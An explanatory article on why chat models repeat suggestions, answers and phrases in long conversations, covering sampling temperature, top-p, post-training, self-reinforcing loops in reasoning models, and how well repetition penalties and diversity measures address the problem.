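# Why chatbots repeat themselves in long conversations, and how users react

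## How a chat model writes a reply, and what counts as repeating itself

Chat models are the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They are language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of it. In a long conversation they often repeat a sentence, an answer or a piece of advice, and they may do so even after the user has asked for something else. Each user message and each model reply counts as one turn.

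An invented conversation shows a common form of the problem. A user who cannot fall asleep asks a chatbot for help. The reply begins "Put your phone away an hour before bed" and also recommends a cool bedroom and slow breathing. The user asks for a different way to fall asleep. The next reply begins "Keep screens out of the last hour before bed" and recommends a lower thermostat setting and a breathing exercise. The user objects that these are the same tips and asks again for a different way. The chatbot suggests charging the phone in the kitchen, opening a window and counting breaths. When the user asks a third time for a different way, it suggests a paper book instead of scrolling, a lighter blanket and a longer out-breath.

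The user has asked three times for a different method and still has the original three methods, even though no sentence occurs twice in these four replies. A reader who saw only one reply would find little wrong with it. The last reply is a borderline case, since a paper book is arguably a new idea.

### Four kinds of repetition

The sleep tips are recycled suggestions, meaning ideas or advice that a model gives again in the same conversation, often in new words. A word-for-word loop is a cruder kind of repetition, in which the model produces the same string over and over ("Put your phone away. Put your phone away."), sometimes until the software cuts it off.

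A model can also repeat an answer while rewording the explanation. Suppose a user has to get up at 6:30 and asks when to go to bed to get eight hours of sleep. The chatbot says 11:30, which is an hour too late. When the user tells it to try again, it words the arithmetic differently but arrives at 11:30 again.

The hardest kind of repetition to notice is the same conversational move with new content. The user writes that worry about work keeps them awake, and the chatbot advises them to write a list of worries. The user adds that their employer has cut their hours, and the chatbot advises them to ask for a meeting. The user mentions that their partner is worried, and the chatbot advises the couple to draw up a budget together. All three replies give advice, and none asks a question. Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) studied this pattern in emotional-support chats in *Discourse Diversity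 in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue*. They use the term "tactic stickiness" for the probability that a move in one reply appears again in the next.

These distinctions affect which fixes work. A developer can stop a loop with a rule that forbids the model to write the same string of words twice. As the machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka points out, such a rule can still let the model repeat an idea in different words, so it would not block the sleep tips.

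### How the model writes a reply

A chat app shows messages separately, but the model receives them as one continuous text. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models, describes the conversion. Software adds markers showing whether the user or the assistant wrote each message, then joins everything into a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It usually ends the sequence with a marker that opens a new assistant message. Without that marker, some models continue the user's message instead of answering it, because all they do is continue a sequence.

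Before writing a reply, the model reads the context, which normally holds the whole conversation so far. It keeps no separate record of what it wrote earlier. OpenAI tells developers that each text request is independent, so they have to append the previous reply to the next request, as in its example of a user who asks for a joke and then for another. Anthropic likewise tells developers in *Using the Messages API* to send the full history each time, although both companies now also offer to store it for them. Anthropic adds that developers may write the earlier assistant messages themselves instead of using replies from its model, Claude. The model therefore receives an old reply as text marked "assistant", whoever wrote it.

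Old replies are worth keeping in the context because users refer to them. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for references and then writes that the second one is not working. A model that cannot see its own list cannot identify that reference. According to *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026), removing the assistant's messages deletes what such a turn depends on.

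After processing the context, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software then picks one at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling, and adds it to the text. This process repeats with the lengthened text until the reply is complete. Each token therefore depends on all the text before it, including the user's messages, the earlier replies and the current reply so far. One consequence is self-reinforcement, in which a sentence becomes more probable each time it appears in the context.

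When the chatbot in the sleep conversation repeats its tips, the text it is writing from still includes the earlier tips and the user's complaint about them. A chatbot can lose track of earlier messages when a conversation outgrows the context window, the maximum number of tokens in one request. OpenAI gives that maximum as 128,000 tokens for GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and Anthropic gives it as one million for Claude Opus 5. Four short replies about sleep are far below both limits.

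### Temperature

How much chance there is in each step depends on a setting called temperature. The model first computes a score z for every token, and the software turns the scores into probabilities. Raschka gives the standard formula, in which T is the temperature:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}, \qquad T > 0$$

The probability of token i is proportional to exp(z_i/T), and the sum below the line makes all the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose that the chatbot is about to name a sleep tip and that only three tokens are possible: "phone" with a score of 2, "tea" with 1 and "walk" with 0. Rounded to two decimals, the probabilities are:

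| Temperature | "phone" (score 2) | "tea" (score 1) | "walk" (score 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

Lowering the temperature makes the most likely token more likely, and raising it makes that token less likely, but the order of the three never changes. If the scores stayed the same from turn to turn, the probability of "phone" coming up in three replies in a row would be 0.65 at T = 0.5, 0.29 at T = 1 and 0.13 at T = 2. In a real conversation, the scores change. The user's request for something different should lower the score of "phone", while the word's presence in earlier replies may raise it.

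Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, and is the limit of the formula as T approaches zero. Setting T to 0 would mean dividing by zero, so many services treat a setting of 0 as a request for greedy decoding. Even then the output can vary. Anthropic notes that temperature 0 never guaranteed identical outputs on its earlier models.

Other settings remove unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold. In Raschka's example, five tokens have probabilities of 0.50, 0.25, 0.15, 0.07 and 0.03, and a top-p of 0.80 keeps the first three. If the most likely token had a probability of 0.88, top-p would keep only that token, and the choice would no longer be random.

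All these settings act on tokens, which are much smaller than ideas. If the model draws "screens" instead of "phone", the sentence can still end in the same advice. Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, tested the models of that time and concluded that temperature and similar settings mostly change a text's form and have little effect on its content.

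Developers can no longer adjust the temperature of several recent models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells them to remove the setting whenever the model reasons before it answers, which GPT-6 Astra always does. Anthropic's interface has returned an error for any non-default temperature since Claude Opus 4.7, and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI says the temperature of its Kimi K2.6 cannot be changed. A user who gets the same tips from one of these models therefore cannot raise the temperature to get more varied ones.

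### Post-training

The scores come from training. In pre-training, a model learns to predict text by training on a huge collection of it. Post-training then turns it into an assistant using example conversations, comparisons of replies by people or other models, and rewards for replies that pass some test. Post-training changes the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine the scores, whereas temperature only rescales the scores afterwards. If post-training raised the score of "phone" from 2 to 6, its probability would be 0.88 even at T = 2, about as high as it was at T = 0.5 before. Post-training may also favour repetition through what it rewards. Zhan and colleagues observe that earlier training methods for supportive chat optimised each reply without accounting for how replies change over a conversation. Under such a method, advice that earns a high reward in the first reply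 can earn it again in the fourth.

### Sameness between conversations

A model that gives two people the same answer in separate chats is not repeating itself in the sense of the sleep example. TWiT's *Here's Why AI Sounds So Generic* (2026) describes a test from October 2026 in which the podcast host Mikah Sargent asked GPT-6, in five new chats, for a text message cancelling dinner with a friend. Three replies contained the words "I need to cancel dinner tonight", and the other two were identical to each other. No chat had access to the others, so no reply could have been copied from an earlier one. The similarity must come from the model, settings and request that the chats shared. Researchers call this kind of loss of variety mode collapse, and some attribute it to post-training, but five chats are too few to establish the cause here.

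Within one conversation, the model's input includes its earlier replies, which give it the information it needs to avoid repeating tips but also text to copy. The two kinds of sameness can still have the same cause. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) reports that six models from three families answer people in distress according to one template. They begin by paraphrasing and validating what the person wrote, then alternate between advice and information. A model that starts from the same template at every turn will repeat these moves within a conversation even if it doesn't copy its earlier replies.

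### Measuring repetition

The simplest measures count shared word sequences. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) took the distinct four-word sequences in each reply and calculated what fraction had appeared in any earlier turn. This catches a sentence copied from an earlier reply, but not a word-for-word loop inside a single reply, because it counts each sequence only once and compares it only with earlier turns. Another common measure, which Tevet and Berant describe, does catch loops. It divides the number of different word sequences in a set of sentences by the total number, so the ratio falls as sequences are repeated. Both measures miss the repetition in the sleep tips, because "Put your phone away an hour before bed" and "Keep screens out of the last hour before bed" have no four-word sequence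 in common.

To catch rewording, researchers compare meanings. A second program turns each sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. Herbster and colleagues counted a sentence as reused if its similarity to any earlier sentence exceeded 0.8, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. If an earlier tip was to keep the bedroom cool, "open a window" might or might not count as reused, depending on the cut-off researchers choose. Both of their measures also rise as a conversation grows, simply because there is more earlier text to match, so a figure for the tenth turn means little unless it is compared with one from another conversation at the same length.

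Researchers have mostly tested these measures on sets of alternative answers to one prompt, but the lesson also applies to conversations. Tevet and Berant had people write replies to the question "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?" One set contained five versions of the same answer, including "Not much", "It was pretty dull" and "Very little, it was uneventful". Measures based on word sequences could not distinguish such sets from sets with five different meanings. Embedding-style measures did better, and human raters did better still. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (Zhang, Peng and Bollegala, 2025) found the same weakness in a comparison of 12 measures. One word-based measure gave a higher diversity score to four near-identical sentences about a couple walking their dog (0.593) than to four sentences that described different situations (0.486).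 An embedding-based measure ranked the two sets correctly. The study mostly checked the measures against another language model's judgements, which agreed with human annotators about 81% of the time.

To detect repeated conversational moves, which neither approach is made for, researchers label each sentence with a category such as advice, questioning or validation, and compare the categories from one reply to the next. Zhan and colleagues used ten categories and trained a program to apply them. They then ran all three kinds of measure on consecutive replies by human supporters and by three older models. The overlap in word pairs was 0.022 for the humans and between 0.089 and 0.119 for the models. Similarity of meaning was practically the same, at 0.865 for the humans and about 0.86 for the models. Measured by category, the models reused moves at nearly twice the human rate. But the labels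 don't separate new advice from repeated advice. If the chatbot had answered the third request with a tip the user had never heard of, the label would still have been "advice", the same as for the paper book.

### When repeating is right

None of these measures shows whether a repetition was a mistake. Sargent also asked for the capital of Australia in five new chats and got Canberra every time, as he should have. A user who asks for the same fact twice within a conversation should also get the same correct answer. Ordinary prose has to reuse names and technical terms, as computer code does function names. Whether repetition is a mistake depends largely on the request. If the user in the sleep conversation had asked which tip to try first that night, repeating the tip about the phone would have been a good answer.

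## Word-for-word loops, sampling temperature and repetition penalties

In 2019 the best language models could write a passable news story, but only if the software chose their tokens partly at random. When it always chose the most likely token, the story usually ended up repeating one phrase over and over. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) measured how often this happened in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. They had OpenAI's GPT-2 Large generate 5,000 passages, each continuing the opening of a web page (at most 40 tokens) for up to 200 more tokens. They counted a passage as a loop if it ended with at least three copies of the same phrase.

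| How the software chose tokens | Passages ending in a loop |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 73.66% |
| Beam search with 16 candidates | 28.94% |
| Top-k of 40 at temperature 0.7 | 8.86% |
| Top-k of 40 | 0.78% |
| Temperature 0.9 | 0.66% |
| Top-p of 0.95 | 0.36% |
| Sampling with no restrictions | 0.22% |
| Text written by people | 0.28% |

Beam search follows several possible continuations at once and keeps those with the highest total probability, so, like greedy decoding, it selects likely text. When used to continue a story about unicorns in the Andes, it repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over. Unrestricted sampling avoided the loop but produced nonsense about cattle called "Bolivian Cavalleros". Holtzman and colleagues introduced top-p sampling, which removes the very unlikely tokens that turn a text into nonsense but leaves enough choice to avoid most loops.

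The high figure for greedy decoding was puzzling because a model learns by raising the probability of text that people wrote, so one might expect its most probable text to resemble theirs. Holtzman and colleagues compared the two by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each step. Human text had a perplexity of 12.38 and greedy text 1.50. People often pick words that a model rates as unlikely, and the researchers suggested that they do so to avoid stating the obvious. They also thought that training larger models in the same way would probably not solve the problem.

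### Self-reinforcement

Holtzman and colleagues had noticed that a phrase became more probable each time it occurred. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) studied this effect systematically in *Learning to Break the Loop*. For example, they compared the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love", where the context already contains an example of what follows "I love".

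For the full experiment, they trained a model about the size of GPT-2 Large on Wikipedia articles and collected three sets of 1,000 sentences. One set came from Wikipedia articles outside the training data, another came from books, and the third was made of randomly drawn words, with one sentence beginning "fría backed rounds Manganiello". They repeated each sentence 100 times in a row, fed the result to the model and recorded the probability of every token in every copy. Because the model wrote none of the text in this test, any change in probability from one copy to the next came from the copies before it.

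In all three sets, one earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90% of the tokens. With further copies, the average probability kept rising and then levelled off, as did the share of tokens that greedy decoding would have copied. Even random words showed the effect, but the probability rose faster for sentences from Wikipedia and books, which started with a higher probability. Greedy decoding produces sentences with a high initial probability, so a model's own sentences are especially easy for it to repeat.

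Suppose a sentence has ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.5 given the tokens before it. A model that samples will copy the whole sentence about once in a thousand attempts. If each token's probability rises to 0.9, the model will copy the sentence about 35% of the time, and at 0.99 about 90% of the time. Randomness can therefore prevent a loop much more easily than it can end one. Xu and colleagues suggested two reasons why sampling helps. Sampled sentences start with a lower probability than greedy ones, so they are less likely to be repeated, and a random draw can pick a different token partway through a copy.

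The model had hardly any loops to imitate, since only 0.02% of sentences in the Wikipedia text that Xu and colleagues used repeat the one before. They suspected that the model had learned to match its latest words to earlier ones and copy whatever came next, a shortcut that is useful for names and set phrases. To limit this copying, they trained the model further on artificial loops, with a target that lowered the probability of each new copy by a fixed factor. With a factor of 0.5, a token's probability should fall from 0.8 in one copy to 0.4 in the next and 0.2 in the one after. The extra training reduced repetition without making the model worse at predicting ordinary text.

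Most of the evidence on loops, including this experiment, concerns a single text or reply, with no user interrupting to ask for something different. Self-reinforcement should carry over to conversations to some degree, because the model processes its earlier replies as part of the same token sequence. If a chatbot has opened three replies with "I'm sorry you're having trouble sleeping", the context holds three copies of that sentence. But Xu and colleagues placed their copies directly after one another, whereas in a conversation the user's messages and the rest of each reply separate them. Their experiment also provides little evidence about the sleep tips from the invented conversation, where no sentence occurred twice.

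### Repetition in the training data

In *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) blamed loops on the training objective. They argued that training a model only to predict the next token makes it assign too much probability to repeats and common words. Their alternative, unlikelihood training, also lowers the probability of unwanted tokens, and it made text less repetitive even with greedy decoding.

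In *Repetition In Repetition Out*, Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) looked for the cause of repetition in the training text. They took five collections, including Wikipedia, legal texts and scientific papers, and sorted the documents in each by the share of word pairs that repeated an earlier pair. They then split each collection into six parts of equal length and trained a separate GPT-2 model on each part. In all five collections, models trained on more repetitive text also wrote more repetitive text. Their output was more than ten times as repetitive as their training data.

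Highly repetitive documents may also differ from others in subject or style, so this correlation doesn't settle the cause. A second experiment by Li and colleagues gives better evidence because it leaves the documents unchanged. During training, they randomly hid repeated word sequences from the model, which then had to predict the next word without them. Repetition in the model's output fell substantially. They argue that unlikelihood training and the artificial loops of Xu and colleagues work for the same reason, since both penalise repetition during training.

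Li and colleagues measured repetition in the data by counting repeated word pairs, which people reuse constantly and for good reason, even though they almost never write a sentence twice in a row. One of their examples is a Wikipedia passage about army uniforms, which has to mention generals, buttons and rows several times. GPT-2 continued the opening of that passage with "the Army was not aware of the Army's role in the conflict" and then wrote the same clause again. A model can evidently learn to copy from such passages without learning when to stop.

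Among Meta's OPT models, repetition dropped sharply as size increased to 6.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), but further growth brought less and less improvement. Even the 66-billion-parameter model repeated itself a lot under greedy decoding. This partly confirms the prediction by Holtzman and colleagues.

Post-training made a larger difference, at least with suitable examples. Before any such training, 47.8% of the word pairs in text by Meta's Llama 2 were repeats. After training on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers in which 5.5% of word pairs were repeats, the share fell to 15.1%. Training instead on instructions that Li and colleagues had built from Wikipedia, with 10.3% repeats, raised it from 47.8% to 54.1%. A mixture of the two sets gave 41.6%. Alpaca and the Wikipedia set differ in more than their repetition rates, so this comparison isolates the effect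 of repetition less well than the one with hidden words. It is still evidence against the idea that any instruction training cures loops.

Some loops come from simple software errors. Raschka explains that a chat model may keep generating text indefinitely if the software uses the wrong end-of-turn marker or if a bug leaves the latest token out of the next step, and recommends ruling out such errors before changing the temperature. If greedy decoding loops but moderate sampling usually doesn't, the method of choosing tokens is probably part of the problem. If every method loops on many prompts, the trained model, its data or the chat template should be checked.

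### The return of loops in reasoning models

By 2025, loops had become much less common in ordinary chat models. Ginart, Kodali and colleagues write in *Lempel-Ziv Penalty* (2025) that recent frontier chat models largely no longer need a repetition penalty, even with greedy decoding. But loops returned with reasoning models, which write out long workings before they answer.

In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025), Pipis, Garg and colleagues tested nine open reasoning models on 60 problems from AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. They drew 20 responses for each problem at each of six temperatures between 0 and 1. A response counted as looping if any sequence of 30 tokens appeared in it at least 20 times. The table gives the results at temperature 0 for six of the models, under this definition and a looser one. Model sizes are in billions of parameters.

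| Model | 30 tokens, 20 times | 10 tokens, 10 times |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 76% | 89% |
| Qwen-7B | 49% | 74% |
| Qwen-32B | 37% | 64% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% | 84% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% | 72% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% | 49% |

Pipis and colleagues read responses that only the looser definition had counted as loops, and nearly all were false alarms. A calculation, for example, may need the same expression ten times. This definition would make QwQ-32B appear to loop half the time.

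All six models in the table except QwQ-32B are students, meaning they learned from the written reasoning of a stronger model, their teacher. The three Qwen students learned from DeepSeek's R1, and the two OpenThinker3 models learned from QwQ-32B. If OpenThinker3-1.5B had learned its teacher's probabilities perfectly, it would loop in about 4% of responses instead of 30%. Pipis and colleagues therefore see errors in learning as a key cause of loops. This explanation fits the finding that larger models within each family loop less, since a larger student can usually copy its teacher more closely.

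Hard problems also produced more loops. Pipis and colleagues ranked the problems in each contest by how often a model solved them at temperature 0.8, then compared the 20 easiest with the 20 hardest. At temperature 0, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its responses to the hard problems and 13% of its responses to the easy ones. But Microsoft's Phi-4 reasoning models looped more on easy problems. They often found and presented the answer, then repeated sentences such as "We'll produce answer in plain text." On hard problems, they got as far as presenting an answer less often.

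Phi-4-reasoning looped in 43% of its responses, while the ordinary chat version of Phi-4 barely looped. Pipis and colleagues think the difference may come from the reasoning text used in training, which often returns to an earlier point, for example to restate a fact or start again. However, two other chat models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and a small Qwen model, did produce some loops.

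### Why the easy step wins

Pipis and colleagues examined a trace in which OpenThinker3-1.5B fell into such a loop. The problem asks for a probability after twelve letters have been paired into six two-letter words, with the letters of each word in alphabetical order. The model correctly worked out the number of possible pairings. Then it explained that the letters of a word are in alphabetical order, explained it again in slightly different words, and eventually repeated the statement word for word without end.

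Pipis and colleagues explain this kind of failure with a small mathematical result, their Proposition 3.1. Imagine n types of situation that are equally common in the training text. Each type calls for its own hard step, such as the right next move in a proof. The training text takes that step with probability 1 − p. With probability p it takes an easy step that is the same everywhere, such as restating the problem. Now suppose that the student cannot tell the types of situation apart. It has to use the same probabilities in all of them: q₀ for the easy step and q₁ to qₙ for the hard ones. Training looks for the values that maximise

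$$p\log q_0 + \frac{1-p}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log q_i, \qquad q_0+\sum_{i=1}^{n}q_i=1$$

The maximum lies where each probability equals the overall frequency of its step:

$$q_0=p, \qquad q_i=\frac{1-p}{n}$$

With p = 0.3 and n = 5, the easy step keeps its probability of 0.3, while the 0.7 for the hard steps splits into five shares of 0.14. For the student, the easy step is therefore more than twice as likely as the right one, whereas the reverse was true in the training text. Greedy decoding picks the easy step, and picks it again if that step leads back to the same situation. Three types of situation are enough for this, since 0.7 divided by three is about 0.23, which is less than 0.3.

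The proposition describes an extreme case where the student cannot distinguish the situations at all. To test whether a real model would behave similarly, Pipis and colleagues trained a small one to find its way through diagrams. Each diagram had a starting point, a junction with five exits and a goal at the end of one exit. In the training examples, the route moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 and went back to the start with probability 0.3. Under greedy decoding, the model often moved back and forth between the start and the junction. It reached the goal in 5.48% of cases, while picking an exit at random would have succeeded in 20%. When the paths were shorter, which made the right exit easier to learn, the model almost never looped.

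In a second experiment, loops appeared even though no step was hard to learn. This time each training route took one of the five exits at random and went back only after reaching a wrong end. A model that had learned this perfectly would give each exit a probability of 0.2. The trained model came close, but it gave certain exits slightly higher probabilities and tended to do the same for those exits on its next visit. Greedy decoding turned this slight bias into a loop, and the model reached the goal in only 44% of cases.

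Copying from the context cannot fully explain that preference. The second-ranked exit also stayed the same from one visit to the next 60% of the time, even though greedy decoding never chose it. So a model may repeat a mistake because it makes the same faulty judgement each time, without copying the earlier mistake. This could matter for a chatbot that repeats a wrong answer after feedback, though Pipis and colleagues did not test conversations.

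Self-reinforcement can then make a loop harder to leave. When one in a thousand training examples in the first diagram task was a pure loop, the model behaved almost normally at first, but after it had returned to the start several times, the probability of returning again rose towards 1.

### Temperature as a stopgap

All nine reasoning models looped less at higher temperatures, but Pipis and colleagues call temperature a stopgap because it changes how the software uses the probabilities without correcting the errors in them. Temperature can do little in the proposition, where the student takes the right step 14% of the time at temperature 1. Applying the temperature formula to the same probabilities gives 10% at temperature 0.5 and 15.5% at temperature 2. No temperature can raise the figure above one in six, the value at which all six steps are equally likely. In the training text, the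 figure was 70%.

A student model at temperature 1 will still leave the loop eventually, so its response is long but not endless. If every step except the one out of the loop leads back to the same situation, the student needs about seven attempts on average, compared with about 1.4 for a perfect student.

The experiments followed this pattern. In a version of the first diagram task whose training routes sometimes included a wrong exit, the model almost never reached the goal at temperature 0 but succeeded about 72% of the time at temperature 1. However, its responses averaged 67.4 tokens, while a perfect student's would have averaged 24.6. Raising the temperature worked much better in the task with only a slight preference among exits. Success rose to about 99%, and the responses were no longer than a perfect student's. These figures come from a corrected version of the paper, issued after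 a reader found a mistake in how Pipis and colleagues had trained the small models.

They also returned to the problem with the twelve letters and let both models continue from the point where the final loop began. GPT-5, acting as judge, found an idea that would help solve the problem in only one of 50 continuations by OpenThinker3-1.5B at temperature 0.7, and in eight at temperature 1. For its teacher, QwQ-32B, the numbers were 34 and 32. Raising the temperature helped the student find useful ideas, but it still found them far less often than the teacher, which had learned them properly.

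Temperature may have a similar limit in a conversation about sleep. If a model gives nearly all its probability to a few standard tips, a higher temperature will bring up other tips more often, including unsuitable ones, because it cannot select only those that are both new and good. This reasoning extrapolates from mathematics problems, since neither Holtzman and colleagues nor Pipis and colleagues studied repeated advice.

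### Penalties for used tokens

A temperature setting treats used and unused tokens alike. Repetition penalties lower the scores of tokens that have already appeared. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, proposed one of the earliest for language models. They wanted a model that could answer factual questions reliably without falling into loops. Asked for the capital of Australia, a good model gives Canberra the highest probability, but Sydney and Melbourne get some as well. Sampling will therefore sometimes produce a wrong answer. Greedy decoding gives the right one, but it is prone to loops in longer texts. Their solution was to decode almost greedily and divide the score of every used token by a number θ:

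$$p_i=\frac{\exp\left(z_i/(T\cdot I_i)\right)}{\sum_j\exp\left(z_j/(T\cdot I_j)\right)}, \qquad I_i=\begin{cases}\theta & \text{if token } i \text{ has already appeared}\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Keskar and colleagues found that a θ of about 1.2 worked well. In the earlier example of three possible sleep tips, "phone" had a score of 2, "tea" had 1 and "walk" had 0. If the chatbot has already used "phone", a θ of 1.2 lowers that word's score to 1.67. At temperature 1, its probability falls from 0.67 to 0.59, which is still the highest of the three, so greedy decoding would still choose it. Only a θ above 2 would put "tea" first. The penalty is the same whether "phone" has appeared once or twenty times.

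Dividing a negative score by θ raises it, which makes the used token more likely. With θ = 1.2, for example, a score of −2 becomes −1.67. Practical versions of the penalty avoid this by multiplying negative scores by θ instead.

OpenAI's two penalties subtract from the score. The formula in OpenAI's *Advanced usage*, a guide for developers, amounts to this:

$$z_j' = z_j - c_j\,\alpha_{\text{frequency}} - [c_j>0]\,\alpha_{\text{presence}}$$

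Here c_j is the number of times the model has already produced token j, and the expression in square brackets is 1 if that number is above zero and 0 otherwise. The presence penalty applies once, however often the token has appeared, while the frequency penalty grows with every use. Suppose the chatbot has used the token "phone" three times and both penalties are 0.5. Its score falls by 3 × 0.5 for frequency plus 0.5 for presence, a total of 2.0. At temperature 1, this multiplies the token's weight, which is the exponential of its score, by exp(−2), or about 0.135.

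The probability of "phone" falls less steeply than its weight, because each token's weight is divided by the total, which has also fallen. With the scores from the example, "phone" drops from 0.67 to 0.21, while "tea" rises from 0.24 to 0.58. Greedy decoding would now choose "tea", so in this simple case the penalties do what the user wanted.

Repetition penalties would do much less to prevent repeated advice in a real conversation about sleep. After "Put your phone away an hour before bed", the penalties lower the scores of "phone" and "away", but "screens" keeps its full score. "Keep screens out of the last hour before bed" therefore becomes relatively more likely. A penalty on words can push a model to reword a suggestion it has already made, which makes the repetition harder to notice.

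A penalty's effect also depends on which text the software counts. OpenAI's formula counts tokens that the model has sampled. Read literally, this excludes earlier replies that a developer sends back as input in the next request. Ginart and colleagues, however, describe the frequency penalty as proportional to a token's count in the context, which would include those replies. A penalty that starts from zero with each reply can stop a loop within that reply, but it cannot discourage the chatbot from repeating a tip from the previous one.

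### Names, code and full stops

OpenAI suggests penalty values between about 0.1 and 1 to reduce repetition somewhat. Developers can go up to 2 to suppress it strongly, but OpenAI warns that this can noticeably lower the quality of the text. Penalties can cause errors when a text has to repeat names and terms. If a penalty makes the model rename a function halfway through a program, the program may stop working. A penalty can also make a quotation differ from its source. Raschka recommends conservative settings for these reasons, and adds that penalties can cause similar errors in structured data with recurring field names.

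Long texts make the problem worse. If a reply has already used 40 full stops, a frequency penalty of 0.3 lowers the full stop's score by 12 points and shrinks its weight to about six millionths of what it was. The model can then hardly end a sentence unless the full stop's original score was overwhelming. A reasoning model's working can run to thousands of tokens, and Ginart and colleagues found that the frequency penalty failed badly there even at low values. With QwQ-32B at temperature 0 and a penalty of 0.3, one token repeated until its penalty became too large, and then another token did the same.

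The repetition penalty of Keskar and colleagues did better in the same tests, because it doesn't grow each time a token is used. Even so, up to about 4% of responses ended in loops at low temperatures, depending on the model and the task. Raising the penalty's strength, θ, would have made it harder for the model to use spaces and full stops.

Ginart and colleagues proposed a penalty based on sequences of tokens instead of single tokens. It uses a method from file compression, in which programs such as gzip save space by replacing a repeated passage with a short reference to the earlier one. The method estimates how compressible the text would be after each possible next token and disfavours tokens that would make it more compressible. The penalty grows quickly with the length of a copied passage and shrinks with distance from the original. In tests with two reasoning models on mathematics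 and science questions, it reduced loops to practically zero without lowering the models' scores.

This penalty also has limits. It may get in the way when a user wants repetition, such as the letter "a" a hundred times. In the tests, it compared new text with a window of only 512 tokens, or fewer than 400 words by OpenAI's rule of thumb that a token is about three quarters of an English word. In a conversation with long replies, the original version of a recycled suggestion would often fall outside this window.

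### The bot that kept asking how the user was

A GPT-3-era example from *Dealing with repetition in dialogue*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, shows the difference between repeated tokens and repeated meaning. A developer describes a chatbot named Eve that greets the user and asks how they are. The user says they are good and asks the same question back. Eve answers that it is doing well and then asks "and you?", although the user has just told it.

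The developer's program reliably detected such repetitions. Whenever it found one, the software generated several new replies at a higher temperature and with higher frequency and presence penalties, but Eve still kept asking how the user was.

The penalties had few repeated tokens to act on because Eve changed its wording. Its first question was "how are you?" and its second was "and you?", which share only "you" and the question mark. Suppose both penalties are 0.5 and the software counts the first reply. Each of these two tokens then loses 1.0 from its score and keeps about 37% of its weight. But "you" is almost inevitable after "I'm doing well and", so if its probability was 98% before the penalties, it would still be about 95% after them. Even if the penalties kept "you" out of the reply, Eve could ask "How about yourself?" instead.

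Higher temperature has a similar weakness. It makes unusual wordings of the reply more likely, but the habit of asking back is common in the human conversations from which models learn. One forum user pointed out that people do it too, and advised training Eve on idealised dialogue, such as a film script, rather than real chats. Others suggested clearer instructions or an example of a conversation without repetition. One wrote that telling the model to change the subject or ask a follow-up question had worked for them.

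The thread is a single developer's account and omits the exact settings and number of attempts, so it can't show how often penalties fail, but it is consistent with how they work. The formulas use token counts and scores, and don't track whether the user has already answered a question. Training can have the same limitation. A model that Zhan and colleagues trained to vary its tokens kept using the same conversational moves. Penalties also don't account for whether an answer is correct. If a chatbot has wrongly given 11:30 as a bedtime, a penalty on those digits makes another time more likely, but it would do the same if 11:30 had been right.

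### Controls still available in late 2026

Developers have lost other controls besides temperature on the newest models. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) also rules out custom values of top-p for GPT-6 Astra. Developers cannot switch off reasoning on GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model, either. They can on some of OpenAI's other models, which accept custom values of temperature and top-p when reasoning is off. The table also includes two Anthropic models offered through other companies. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* describes the model on Amazon's cloud service Bedrock, and OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* is for customers of OpenRouter, which gives access to models from many developers.

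| Model | Temperature | Top-p |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | Not adjustable | Not adjustable |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Adjustable with reasoning off | Adjustable with reasoning off |
| Claude Fable 5.1 on Bedrock | 1.0 or unset | 0.99 or unset |
| Claude 5 Sonnet through OpenRouter | Ignored | Ignored |

Sending a high temperature to Claude 5 Sonnet through OpenRouter has no effect, because the setting never reaches the model. A developer who doesn't know this might conclude that temperature has no influence on repetition.

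It is less clear which models accept the frequency and presence penalties. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its interfaces, warns that supported settings can differ between models, particularly for newer reasoning models. In the forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, developers complained that GPT-5 models had stopped accepting temperature and the presence penalty, which one of them considered vital for certain kinds of writing. Another replied with code that still set both penalties for the version of GPT-5 used in ChatGPT. In a later thread, *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models*, a developer reported that some reasoning models accept both penalties when their reasoning is off, although this is undocumented. The forum posts are reports by individual developers, and OpenAI can change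 what a model accepts at any time.

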